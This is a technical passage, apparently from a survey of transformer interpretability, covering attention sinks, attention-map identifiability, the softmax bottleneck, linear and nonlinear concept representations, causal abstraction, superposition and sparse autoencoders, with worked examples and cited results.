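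Researchers disagree about why training favors sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks protect deep models from too much mixing. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B, and the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the beginning-of-text token. They predict stronger sinks in larger models and after training on longer contexts, and they report both. But Gu and colleagues found a clear trend with size in only one of five model families. Sun and colleagues attribute sinks mainly to training on short contexts, where sinks let a head ignore distant tokens. The number of sinks in their models hardly changed when they raised the longest context from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, and it fell sharply when they excluded short contexts.

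### Designs that let a head write nothing

If sinks serve to switch heads off, a model with another way to switch them off should have fewer sinks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the current token's vector. In their models, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, one gate per head added only 1.6 million parameters and lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.79. A fixed gate did not have this effect on sinks, as the table above shows, so the gate has to depend on the input.

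A variant with a separate gate for each of the head's internal coordinates did slightly better still, with a perplexity of 5.76. But these gates sit between $W_V$ and $W_O$, so no single matrix $W_{OV}$ describes the head, and an interpreter has to record the gates for every token. The interpreter also can no longer freely change the basis on the value side, because the gates act on particular coordinates.

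OpenAI instead added a learned number $b$ for each head to the softmax of the gpt-oss models:

$$a_{i,j}=\frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{k\le i}e^{s_{i,k}}}.$$

The weights on real tokens now add up to less than one, and if all scores are far below $b$, the head writes almost nothing. Adding a constant to all scores now changes how much of the total weight goes to real tokens. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), MiMo-V2-Flash uses the same method.

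This switch becomes weaker in long contexts. If all the scores are equal and $b$ exceeds them by 10, the sink term makes up 69% of the total with 10,000 tokens, but only 14% with 131,072, the longest context of gpt-oss. A multiplicative gate does not weaken in this way, because its value does not depend on the number of tokens.

The extra term in gpt-oss also cannot do everything a sink token does, because it contributes no vector. A sink token is a real token and can have a nonzero value, which lets a head write a fixed vector by default. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) suggests that this difference is why gpt-oss still has massive activations at the first token.

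Unnormalized attention drops the constraint. With sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on that token's own score, and Gu and colleagues found no sinks in such models with up to a billion parameters. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that moderately weakening sinks after training improved a model's results, but removing them completely made the results worse.

### Attention maps as explanations

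Interpretability researchers often display attention weights as a map of which tokens influenced which. The head does use exactly these weights, but different weights could have produced the same output. Suppose a head of width one attends to three tokens with values 0, 1 and 2. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an average of 1, though the middle token gets most of the weight only in the first case.

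*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that different attention weights can give the same output whenever a head attends to more than $d_h+1$ tokens. The vectors $u_jW_{OV}$ span at most $d_h$ dimensions, so some nonzero list of changes to the weights adds up to zero and leaves the output unchanged. Since softmax weights are all positive, we can make the changes small enough to keep them positive. For a head of width 64 and a text of 512 tokens, the weights can vary in at least 447 independent directions without changing the output.

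To remove this ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, many heads in the middle layers seemed to focus on a separator token, but this focus disappeared after the subtraction. The corrected weights can be negative, so they no longer describe shares of attention. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a correction that keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to one.

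The head could not compute some of these alternative weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) therefore counts only weights that the head's query–key step can produce. With the keys and values fixed, a query has $d_h$ numbers, and producing the same output imposes $d_h$ equations. For almost all keys and values, no slightly different query gives the same output. Brunner and colleagues' theorem thus shows that the output alone doesn't determine the weights, but it doesn't show that a model could easily have used other ones.

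Attention sinks also make attention maps misleading. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, whose transformed value has length 0.1, and 10% to a name, whose transformed value has length 5. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 and the name one of length 0.5, so the name contributes more even though the map shows it getting far less attention. A better map would show the length of $a_{i,j}u_jW_{OV}$, the vector each token adds to the stream.

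But even this measure misses part of what the sink does. If we replace the first token's value with zero, the output hardly changes. If we instead block attention to that token, the name receives all the attention, and its contribution grows from 0.5 to 5. The first token's share of the attention therefore determines how strongly the head copies the name. Researchers who ablate a sink should state whether they removed the token's value or its share of the attention.

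## The linear output layer and the claim that concepts are directions

Attention heads copy vectors through linear maps, and the unembedding, the model's last matrix, is also linear. Many interpretability tools assume that concepts inside the model are directions. This provably holds for the difference in score between two possible next tokens, because the unembedding computes those scores linearly. Whether it holds for other concepts, such as the truth of a statement in the prompt, depends on what the model learned in training.

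### What the output layer guarantees

Let $h=N(x_i^L)$ be the final vector after normalization, so that the logit of token $v$ is $h\cdot w_v$. When we compare two tokens $a$ and $b$, the softmax denominators cancel:

$$\ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}=h\cdot(w_a-w_b).$$

If a prompt ends with a yes-or-no question, the model's logit for "yes" minus its logit for "no" is exactly a linear function of $h$, with the same direction for every question.

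The output layer also limits which predictions a model can make. Let the rows of a matrix $H$ be the vectors $h$ for many contexts. The logits for all these contexts are $HW_U$, and because $H$ has only $d$ columns, this matrix has rank at most $d$. GPT-2 Small has a stream of 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so its logits vary in at most 768 independent ways. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every logit in a context, which raises the rank by at most one. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) concludes that if the true log-probabilities of text form a matrix of rank greater than $d+1$, no weights can reproduce them in every context.

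For example, suppose $d=1$, there is no normalization, and three tokens have the unembeddings $-1$, $0$ and $1$. Their logits are $-h$, $0$ and $h$, so the middle token has probability $1/(e^{-h}+1+e^{h})$, which never exceeds one third. No earlier layer can make this token the most likely one. In two dimensions, each token can be the most likely one if the three unembeddings are at the corners of a triangle.

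Because of the low rank, steering at the last layer also has side effects. If the vocabulary has at least $d+2$ tokens, then for almost all unembeddings, no change to $h$ can make one token more likely without changing the relative odds of the other tokens.

Yang and colleagues could not prove that natural language exceeds the limit, since nobody knows the true probabilities. Their evidence is that a design without the limit did better. It computes several softmax distributions from several vectors and averages the probabilities. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, a recurrent network of this kind with 22 million parameters reached a perplexity of 54.4, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary one with 24 million. The formula for log-odds also does not hold for the mixture, because the logarithm of a sum of softmaxes is not linear in the vectors. In a model with this design, even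 the preference for "yes" over "no" would not have to be a direction.

### When two models make the same predictions

The formula for log-odds has a further consequence, which Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove for a family of models that includes GPT-2 and GPT-3. Suppose two models of the same width give every token the same probability after every prompt $x$. Their log-odds are then equal as well:

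$$h(x)\cdot(w_a-w_b)=h'(x)\cdot(w'_a-w'_b).$$

Choose $d$ pairs of tokens and make the differences of their unembeddings the columns of two $d\times d$ matrices, $D$ for the first model and $D'$ for the second. Then $h(x)D=h'(x)D'$ for every prompt, and if both matrices are invertible,

$$h'(x)=h(x)\,D\,D'^{-1}.$$

The final vectors of the two models therefore differ only by a fixed linear map. If a probe $v$ reads a concept from the first model as $h(x)v$, the probe $D'D^{-1}v$ gives the same number for the second.

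The diversity condition requires that we can find invertible matrices. This takes at least $d+1$ tokens whose unembeddings don't all lie in a smaller subspace, which almost all weights satisfy when the vocabulary is larger than the stream is wide. The result is a conditional property because it also requires the two models to make identical predictions, which is harder to satisfy.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to models of different widths and drops the diversity condition. The linear relation then covers only the parts of the final vectors that affect the logits. For example, if all differences between unembeddings lie in a plane, a third coordinate of $h$ never affects the output, and two models with the same predictions can store completely different things in it.

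Marconato and colleagues also ask when a linear probe can predict a model's answer to a question before the question appears. For example, a text might be followed by the question "Is the text written in English?" In some models, the final vector after the text and the question may be an affine function of the final vector after the text alone, at least in the directions that affect the answer. A linear probe on the earlier vector can then predict the probabilities that the model will give to "yes" and "no" after the question. Marconato and colleagues prove that if one model has this property, every model with the same predictions has it too, provided that the directions involved affect the logits. For such concepts, linearity is determined by the probabilities that a model gives to text. The theorem does not determine which concepts have the property.

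It also doesn't explain everything researchers see. The differences "easy" minus "easiest" and "lucky" minus "luckiest" have to stay parallel across equivalent models only within the subspace that affects the logits, but plots of real models often show such parallels along the directions of greatest variance in the whole space. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the choice of width, the training algorithm or the architecture might explain this.

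### When the predictions are only close

Two separately trained models never agree exactly, so the guarantee does not cover them. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) measure the gap between two models with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\sum_v P(v)\ln\big(P(v)/P'(v)\big)$ over contexts. They prove that this divergence can be arbitrarily small while the models' final vectors are far from linearly related.

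This is because the divergence weights each token by its probability, while the proof of the linear relation weights all log-odds equally. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the log-odds differ by 6.9, but the token adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence.

In the first model, the construction places each final vector near the unembedding of its most likely token. The second model uses the same arrangement with some tokens' places swapped. As the unembeddings become longer, both models put almost all their probability on the same token, so the remaining differences between their output distributions become very small. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relation between the two models' final vectors.

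| Length of the unembeddings | Divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final vectors. Two of them had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The classifiers' predictions also differed, with a divergence of about 1.1, so this is a weaker case than the theorem describes. Two dimensions also leave little room for ten classes. On an artificial task, wider networks learned more similar representations, which gives some hope that large language models do too.

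Nielsen and colleagues restore a guarantee by using a stricter distance that also counts differences on unlikely outputs. They prove that if this distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the dissimilarity between representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. For a stream of 4,096 dimensions, this bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.00012. The bound was already too loose to apply to their image classifiers.

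All these theorems concern the final vector, but interpretability researchers usually apply probes and steering vectors to middle layers. Nielsen and colleagues describe proving a comparable result for those layers as an open problem.

### Three meanings of "linear"

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch define the hypothesis using counterfactual pairs, which differ in one concept, like "king" and "queen". A concept is linear in this sense if changing it always moves the representation in the same direction. They connect this definition to two others, that a linear probe can read the concept and that adding a vector can change it. They also found such directions in LLaMA-2.

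One of the three can hold without the others. Suppose a model stores a quantity $c$ as the vector $(c,c^2)$. A linear probe reads $c$ perfectly from the first coordinate. But going from 0 to 1 adds $(1,1)$, while going from 2 to 3 adds $(1,5)$. If we steer with $(1,1)$ at $c=2$, we get $(3,5)$, which the model never produces by itself. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that steering along its direction will work.

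### Does the architecture explain linear concepts?

Saurez and colleagues argue that the transformer architecture does imply that concepts are directions. They use the term "linear interface" for attention's value–output matrices and for the unembedding, and they consider features that a linear readout can recover after such an interface. Combining the interface and the readout gives a vector $w_f$ such that, for a state $h$, $h\cdot w_f$ depends only on the value of the feature $f$. If $f$ has the same value in two contexts, the difference between their states is therefore orthogonal to $w_f$. Saurez and colleagues then split every state into a part relevant to the feature and an irrelevant part orthogonal to $w_f$, and conclude that the relevant parts lie in one subspace that is the same in all contexts.

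The conclusion adds little to the premise, because the proof labels whatever lies along $w_f$ as relevant. In the example $(c,c^2)$, the theorem identifies the first coordinate and treats the second as irrelevant, although the second also determines $c$ when $c$ is positive. A later MLP could compute $c$ from the second coordinate, so erasing the direction $w_f$ does not necessarily erase the concept.

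The paper's measurements also suggest that the architecture doesn't determine which concepts have usable directions. One test was to classify sentences by comparing them with the vector of a class name such as "fear", without training a classifier. It used LLaMA3-8B and GPT-2 Small, which both satisfy the theorem's architectural assumptions. On sentences expressing six emotions, the best attention head in LLaMA3-8B was right 52% of the time. The best head in GPT-2 Small was right 17% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

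In another experiment, they replaced the unembedding of a two-layer transformer with an MLP and trained the model to divide modulo 97. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems. A linear probe on the MLP's input vectors reached only about 20%, which is still well above the 1% expected by chance. In some training runs, the embeddings formed a circle, on which division becomes rotation, and the linear probe also succeeded in those runs.

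Saurez and colleagues take this as evidence that linear output layers force linear structure. But if an accurate model has an ordinary unembedding, a linear probe for the answer must succeed, because the unembedding is itself such a probe. The result is more informative about middle layers, where the MLP blocks of every ordinary transformer read the stream nonlinearly, as the MLP head did. The experiment therefore suggests that features read by these blocks don't have to be linear either. The runs that produced a circle without a linear output layer show that something else can also favor linear structure.

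The main theorem also leaves out the final normalization. Suppose a feature's component along its direction is 2 in one context and 3 in another, but the stream's scale is 1 in the first and 3 in the second. After normalization, the components are 2 and 1, so their order reverses. In an appendix, Saurez and colleagues show that LayerNorm maps any fixed direction not parallel to $(1,\dots,1)$ to another fixed direction. We can therefore apply the theorem to normalized vectors instead, but a threshold on the raw stream does not carry over to them.

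The claim that concepts are directions is harder to support for features that MLPs read, because a feature can pass through a linear interface without having a direction of its own. Suppose two features $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$, and the stream stores them as $(a,b)$. No linear classifier can tell whether they agree, because any line through the plane gets at most three of the four cases right. But two ReLU neurons with inputs $a+b$ and $-a-b$ can, since their outputs sum to 2 when the features agree and 0 otherwise. An attention head can also copy $(a,b)$ to another position for an MLP there to read.

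Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that query–key scores are another exception. Each score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so the direction that matters in the key changes with the query.

They could reply that even nonlinear readers begin with a linear step. A single ReLU neuron is active only on one side of a hyperplane, and for a fixed query, an attention score is linear in the normalized vector of the earlier token. A feature that affects the next token must also change some log-odds, which are linear in the final vector. In the example, agreement has a direction once the MLP has written its result to the stream. This is a good reason to look for directions after the layer that computes a feature, but it does not identify that layer. A feature could also influence the output only by redirecting attention, so that its effects appear in the final vector but the feature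 itself never has a direction.

### Explanations from training and data

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, look for the cause of linear representations in the training objective and gradient descent. In their mathematical model of text, binary concepts determine each next token, and a context determines the values of some concepts but not others. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender.

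Suppose the model has learned that the odds of male to female are the same in all contexts that leave gender open, whichever pair of words we compare. For every such context,

$$h\cdot(w_{\text{king}}-w_{\text{queen}})=h\cdot(w_{\text{man}}-w_{\text{woman}}).$$

The two differences therefore have the same component in the subspace that these vectors $h$ span. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent in the training data, but concepts in real text rarely are.

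Their second theorem doesn't need independence. It considers one context that settles the concept as male, with vector $f_1$, and one that settles it as female, with vector $f_0$. The wrong word should have probability zero in each, so the log-odds should grow without limit. With the context vectors fixed, gradient descent changes the difference $\Delta$ for each pair of words to reduce the loss

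$$e^{-\Delta\cdot f_1}+e^{\Delta\cdot f_0}.$$

Every pair minimizes the same function from a different starting point. The vectors $\Delta$ keep growing, and their directions all converge to the one that separates the two contexts by the widest margin, so "king" minus "queen" becomes parallel to "man" minus "woman".

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is not specific to an architecture, since their model has no attention or layers, only one vector for each token and each context. But the model computes probabilities with a softmax of dot products, so a linear output layer is still part of their explanation. The second theorem covers only a simplified part of training. In simulations, linear representations emerged even with randomly generated dependencies between concepts.

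A third explanation starts from the structure of the data. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences generated from five independent hidden processes, whose outputs at each step are combined into one of 432 arbitrary tokens, so nothing in a token shows that it has parts. To predict the next token, a model has to track the probable states of the processes. It could track all combinations of states together, which takes $3^5-1=242$ dimensions, or each process separately, which takes $5\cdot2=10$.

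A four-layer transformer with a 120-dimensional stream learned the separate version. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance of its activations, and the subspaces for the five processes were nearly orthogonal. The results were similar with 480 dimensions, so lack of space does not explain why the model learned this version.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens at random, which made the separate version less accurate than the joint one. The transformer's representation still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and under heavy noise it later expanded again. Recurrent networks also learned separate representations, but the match was weaker in wider networks.

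This explanation predicts subspaces rather than single directions. In the experiment, each process had a two-dimensional subspace, and the activations formed a complicated pattern within it. The explanation also implies that the result depends on the training text. A concept such as deception would get its own subspace only if it varied in the data somewhat independently of everything else. The experiment used small models and artificial data, so it shows what training can produce when the parts are separate, but not how far ordinary text has such parts.

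The three explanations are compatible. The output layer requires the model's preferences between tokens to be linear, while the data and the optimizer influence which other concepts become linear and in which layers. The recurrent networks and the circles under an MLP head make it unlikely that the transformer architecture is the main cause of this linearity.

### Concepts that are not single directions

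*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B store the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. It also shows that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to add days or months, for example to work out which day comes four days after Monday.

A circle lies in a plane, so it fits the version of the hypothesis that allows subspaces, but not the version with one direction per concept. Linear probes would not distinguish these versions, because a line can separate any one of the seven days on the circle from the other six, so a probe for each day can be perfect. Steering would fail if it used one day's step for another. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Thursday to Friday point 154 degrees apart (three sevenths of a full turn), so adding the first step to Thursday moves it almost directly away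 from Friday.

The circle found in short prompts may matter less in ordinary text. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) took excerpts of web text that end in a weekday, replaced that day with each of the other six, and compared the seven vectors. The preceding text mainly shifted all seven together and did not systematically rotate them to points between two days, where we might have expected to find times such as late Monday. The circle therefore describes the days themselves better than the positions between them.

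Other studies report more complicated shapes. Shai and colleagues place their results alongside work by Gurnee and colleagues (2025), who studied the curved surfaces, or manifolds, that a language model uses in a counting task. On such a surface, the direction in which a quantity increases changes from point to point, as it does for $(c,c^2)$.

A network can also code information by size. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) lists several studies as evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly. In one of them, Csordás and colleagues (2024) found recurrent networks that distinguish stored items by magnitude instead of direction. A simple code of this kind stores two items, $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$, as the number $10a+b$. The four possible values are −11, −9, 9 and 11. The sign gives $a$, but $b$ alternates between −1 and +1 as the number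 increases, so no single threshold can separate its two values.

A transformer normalizes each block's input, which removes the overall length of the stream and so rules out the simplest magnitude code. Other magnitude codes remain possible because normalization preserves the ratio between two coordinates. For example, the model could store $10a+b$ in one coordinate and a constant in another.

Even a concept that has a direction may not keep it. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen and colleagues followed directions that correlate with properties such as factuality. Statements represented as factual at the beginning of a conversation could be represented as non-factual at the end, and vice versa. The change mainly affected information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of general information usually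 remained stable. Steering along the same direction could also have very different effects at different points in the conversation.

The theorem of Saurez and colleagues assumes one readout that works in every context, but the readout for factuality did not work throughout these conversations. A developer who validates a lie detector on short, separate statements would not notice the problem, since it appears only after the conversation has changed how the model represents the topic.

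### Why interpreters can't simply drop linearity

Sutter and colleagues show a problem with using nonlinear tools to look for concepts that may be nonlinear. They study causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher picks a variable in the algorithm and looks for a corresponding part of the network's hidden state. The researcher then applies activation patching to that part and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would if the variable were changed.

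To find the part, the method first recodes the hidden state with an invertible function called an alignment map. Researchers usually restrict this map to rotations and reflections, so the variable has to occupy a linear subspace. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves the task passes the test on every network that solves the task. They assume that there are countably many possible inputs, that different inputs give different hidden states, that every layer has states leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

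The proof works because the map is unrestricted and every input has its own hidden state. The map can therefore identify the input from the hidden state, compute the algorithm's variable itself and put it in the chosen coordinates. After the researcher changes those coordinates, the inverse map can output a hidden state that leads to the output the algorithm requires. The test then succeeds even if the network never computed the variable. The softmax bottleneck can violate one of the proof's assumptions, because some outputs may be unreachable, like the middle token in the one-dimensional example. In practice, language models seem able to produce all their tokens.

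Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using the name-completion task. The algorithm's variable was whether the names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible nonlinear map, the test gave perfect results even on randomly initialized models, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps gave nearly perfect results only in the fully trained model.

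The proof requires only that some map exists, which might be one that merely memorizes the inputs. But the researchers measured these results on held-out examples, so memorization of the training examples can't fully explain them.

Restricting the map to linear functions therefore makes the test harder to pass, and that makes passing it informative. But if a network stores the variable as whether two features agree, a linear map will miss it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't compute it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

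Researchers can check the result by applying the same kind of map to a randomly initialized network with the same architecture. If the test also succeeds there, its success on the trained network is no evidence that training produced the algorithm. The same check works for a nonlinear probe, which could itself compute a concept from information about the prompt that even an untrained network preserves.

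## How many features fit, and what sparse autoencoders assume

A residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has at most 4,096 mutually orthogonal directions. If features are directions, a model can store more than that only if some of them overlap, which interpretability researchers call superposition. Sparse autoencoders were developed to separate the overlapping features. Geometry limits how many directions fit, but it doesn't determine whether a trained model uses them or whether an autoencoder finds the ones it does use.

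### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

We can measure overlap by the cosine between two directions, which is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if they coincide. Choose $m$ vectors of $d$ entries at random, with each entry equal to $1/\sqrt d$ or $-1/\sqrt d$. Every vector has length 1, and the cosine of any pair is an average of $d$ coin flips, so it is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality gives

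$$\Pr(|\cos|>\mu)\le 2e^{-d\mu^2/2}.$$

There are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. By the union bound, the chance that at least one pair exceeds $\mu$ is no more than the sum of the chances for all pairs, which is less than $m^2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. If $m\le e^{d\mu^2/4}$, this is below 1, so some arrangement of $m$ vectors keeps every cosine within the limit. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use this standard argument. For 4,096 dimensions it gives:

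| Largest cosine allowed | Directions guaranteed to fit |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 13 |
| 0.1 | about 28,000 |
| 0.2 | about $6\times10^{17}$ |

The first row shows that these numbers are lower bounds, not maximums, since 4,096 orthogonal directions fit with cosines of zero. The calculation also doesn't involve a network, so this many directions fit in every model with a stream this wide, including one that stores only three features.

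### What makes a network use the room

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data, so they knew what all the features were. Each input $x$ is a list of feature values. A value is zero with some fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise lies anywhere between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

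$$h=xW,\qquad x'=\operatorname{ReLU}(hW^\top+b).$$

Each row of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature. The loss is the squared error, weighted by how important each feature is.

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features in orthogonal directions and left out the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored additional ones in overlapping directions. When all five were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, their directions formed a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, because in a linear network interference always increases the loss by more than storing the extra features reduces it.

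We can work out this trade-off for two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. The network can store only $x_1$ and always output the mean of $x_2$, which gives an expected loss of $p/3-p^2/4$. Or it can store both as $h=x_1-x_2$ and recover them as $\operatorname{ReLU}(h)$ and $\operatorname{ReLU}(-h)$. Both recovered values are exact unless both features are active, and then each is off by the smaller of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the expected loss is $p^2/3$.

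| Chance that a feature is active | Loss if it stores one | Loss if it stores both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The best arrangement also depends on how important each feature is. At $p=0.1$, ignoring the second feature is still better if its errors count for less than about 6% as much as errors on the first. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on this problem and found that the networks switched abruptly from one arrangement to the other as sparsity and importance changed.

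The equations were the same whether or not the network used superposition, so the architecture can't determine whether it does. In these experiments, superposition depended on the data being sparse enough and on the network reaching a good solution. Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Limits on storing features

Each active feature slightly disturbs the readings of all the others. Suppose 20 features with random directions in 4,096 dimensions are active, each with a value of 1. The typical size of the cosine between two directions is $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$, and 20 such disturbances with random signs add up to about 0.07. But if all 20 features have a cosine of 0.1 with the feature we are reading, and the same sign, the disturbances add up to 2, which is larger than the feature's own value.

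Garg and colleagues require the error to stay below $\varepsilon$ for every possible set of $k$ active features. It is enough to keep all cosines below $\varepsilon/k$, and by the union bound this is possible with

$$d\approx\frac{4k^2\ln m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

dimensions. They also prove that no arrangement can do much better if linear probes have to read the features, since the width must grow at least as fast as $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk$. A nonlinear decoder needs only about $k\log\frac mk$. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly quadruples the width that linear probes need, but only about doubles the width that a nonlinear decoder needs. Adding a ReLU and a bias to each probe doesn't help much.

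The direction that stores a feature can also differ from the direction that reads it. Suppose a model stores "cat" as $(1,0)$ and "happy" as $(1,1)$. The probe $(1,-1)$ reads "cat" perfectly because it is orthogonal to "happy", and $(0,1)$ reads "happy" perfectly because it is orthogonal to "cat". Garg and colleagues prove that a feature's two directions can be almost orthogonal unless we limit the lengths of the vectors. Steering uses the storing direction and probing uses the reading direction, which is another reason a good probe can make a poor steering vector.

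No single number describes a model's capacity. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists seven quantities that come up in discussions of it. Capacity also depends on which errors we tolerate. In *The Ball and the Box* (2026), the number of features that fit grows exponentially with $d/k$ when the stream is wide enough, and the error criterion changes the constant in the exponent. When a layer has to detect combinations of features, one choice of bias reduces the number it can handle from $m$ to $m^{1/4}$, for example from a trillion to a thousand.

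### Limits on computing features

A model also has to compute its features, which takes far more resources than storing them. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that compute the logical AND of pairs of features. A single neuron can do this for one pair, since $\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ is 1 if both features are 1, and 0 otherwise. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons.

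Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, and the neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are. To read the AND of "cat" and "happy", we average the activations of all the neurons connected to both. Other active features affect few of these neurons if the input is sparse, so the average is close to the right answer. A deep network of width $d$ can imitate a logical circuit of width about $d^{1.5}$ by alternating such layers with layers that reduce the accumulated noise.

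In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) reach a width of nearly $d^2$. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), they do so by applying a threshold after each stage. Adler and Shavit also prove that a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features.

A counting argument limits how many ANDs a network can compute without errors. Suppose a layer has to compute a particular list of ANDs of pairs from a million features. There are about $5\times10^{11}$ pairs, so specifying one takes 39 bits. Different lists require different weights, and a $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix with eight-bit entries has only 134 million bits. It can therefore specify at most about 3.5 million ANDs, far fewer than the $10^{17}$ directions available for storing results. Hänni and colleagues' networks can exceed this limit when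 they compute the AND of every pair, because the weights then don't have to encode which pairs to use.

The counting argument applies to any activation function and any pattern of connections, so the limit on computing a chosen list is an exact property. The argument doesn't establish how close trained models come to that limit. Hänni and colleagues point out that their results cover only sparse, two-valued features and that the formulas describe very large networks.

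A sufficiently wide MLP with random weights provably represents the ANDs of sparse features linearly. A probe can therefore find "cat and happy" in an untrained network that never uses the combination.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

A sparse autoencoder maps an activation $x$ to a long list of numbers $f$, called latents, and then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

$$f=\sigma(xW_{\text{enc}}+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=fW_{\text{dec}}+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

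Each row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active latents, such as the sum of their values. The TopK variant drops this penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents.

If we read the latents as the model's features, we make four assumptions:

| Assumption | Kind of claim | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
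| Activations are sums of feature directions | Empirical regularity | Features that lie on curves |
| Only a few features are active at a time | Empirical regularity | Features that are active on most tokens |
| Each feature keeps its direction in every context | Empirical regularity | A direction that changes during a conversation |
| Only one decomposition is correct | Conditional property at best | Features that always occur together |

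The residual stream is exactly a sum of layer outputs, but a layer's output is not a feature, so the sum doesn't establish the first assumption. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether even a significant fraction of the features in real networks are sparse. The matrices that read the stream are the same for every token, which favors a fixed direction for each feature, but the factuality directions discussed earlier still changed during conversations.

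The last assumption can fail when two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate such features. For example, if the two features also always have equal values, one latent for their sum reconstructs the activations as well as two separate latents.

Even when features vary independently, the sparsity penalty can favor the wrong decomposition. Suppose a model stores "blue" as $(1,0)$ and "square" as $(0,1)$, so that a blue square is $(1,1)$. Two latents, each with a value of 1, reconstruct it with a total penalty of 2. A single "blue square" latent with direction $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it with a penalty of about 1.41. With three colors and three shapes, an autoencoder with nine latents can therefore lower its penalty by learning all nine combinations instead of the six features.

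### Dictionaries that depend on size and seed

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found such combinations in practice in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They trained eight autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and transferred latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some transferred latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller dictionary. Adding these usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information they contained. The other transferred latents mostly duplicated ones it already had.

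A larger dictionary is more complete, but its latents aren't necessarily more basic. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, and it split many of them into simpler parts. A latent for "Einstein", for example, became "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They suggest choosing the dictionary's size to suit the task. This is sensible for a tool, but it means that the number of latents is not a count of the model's features.

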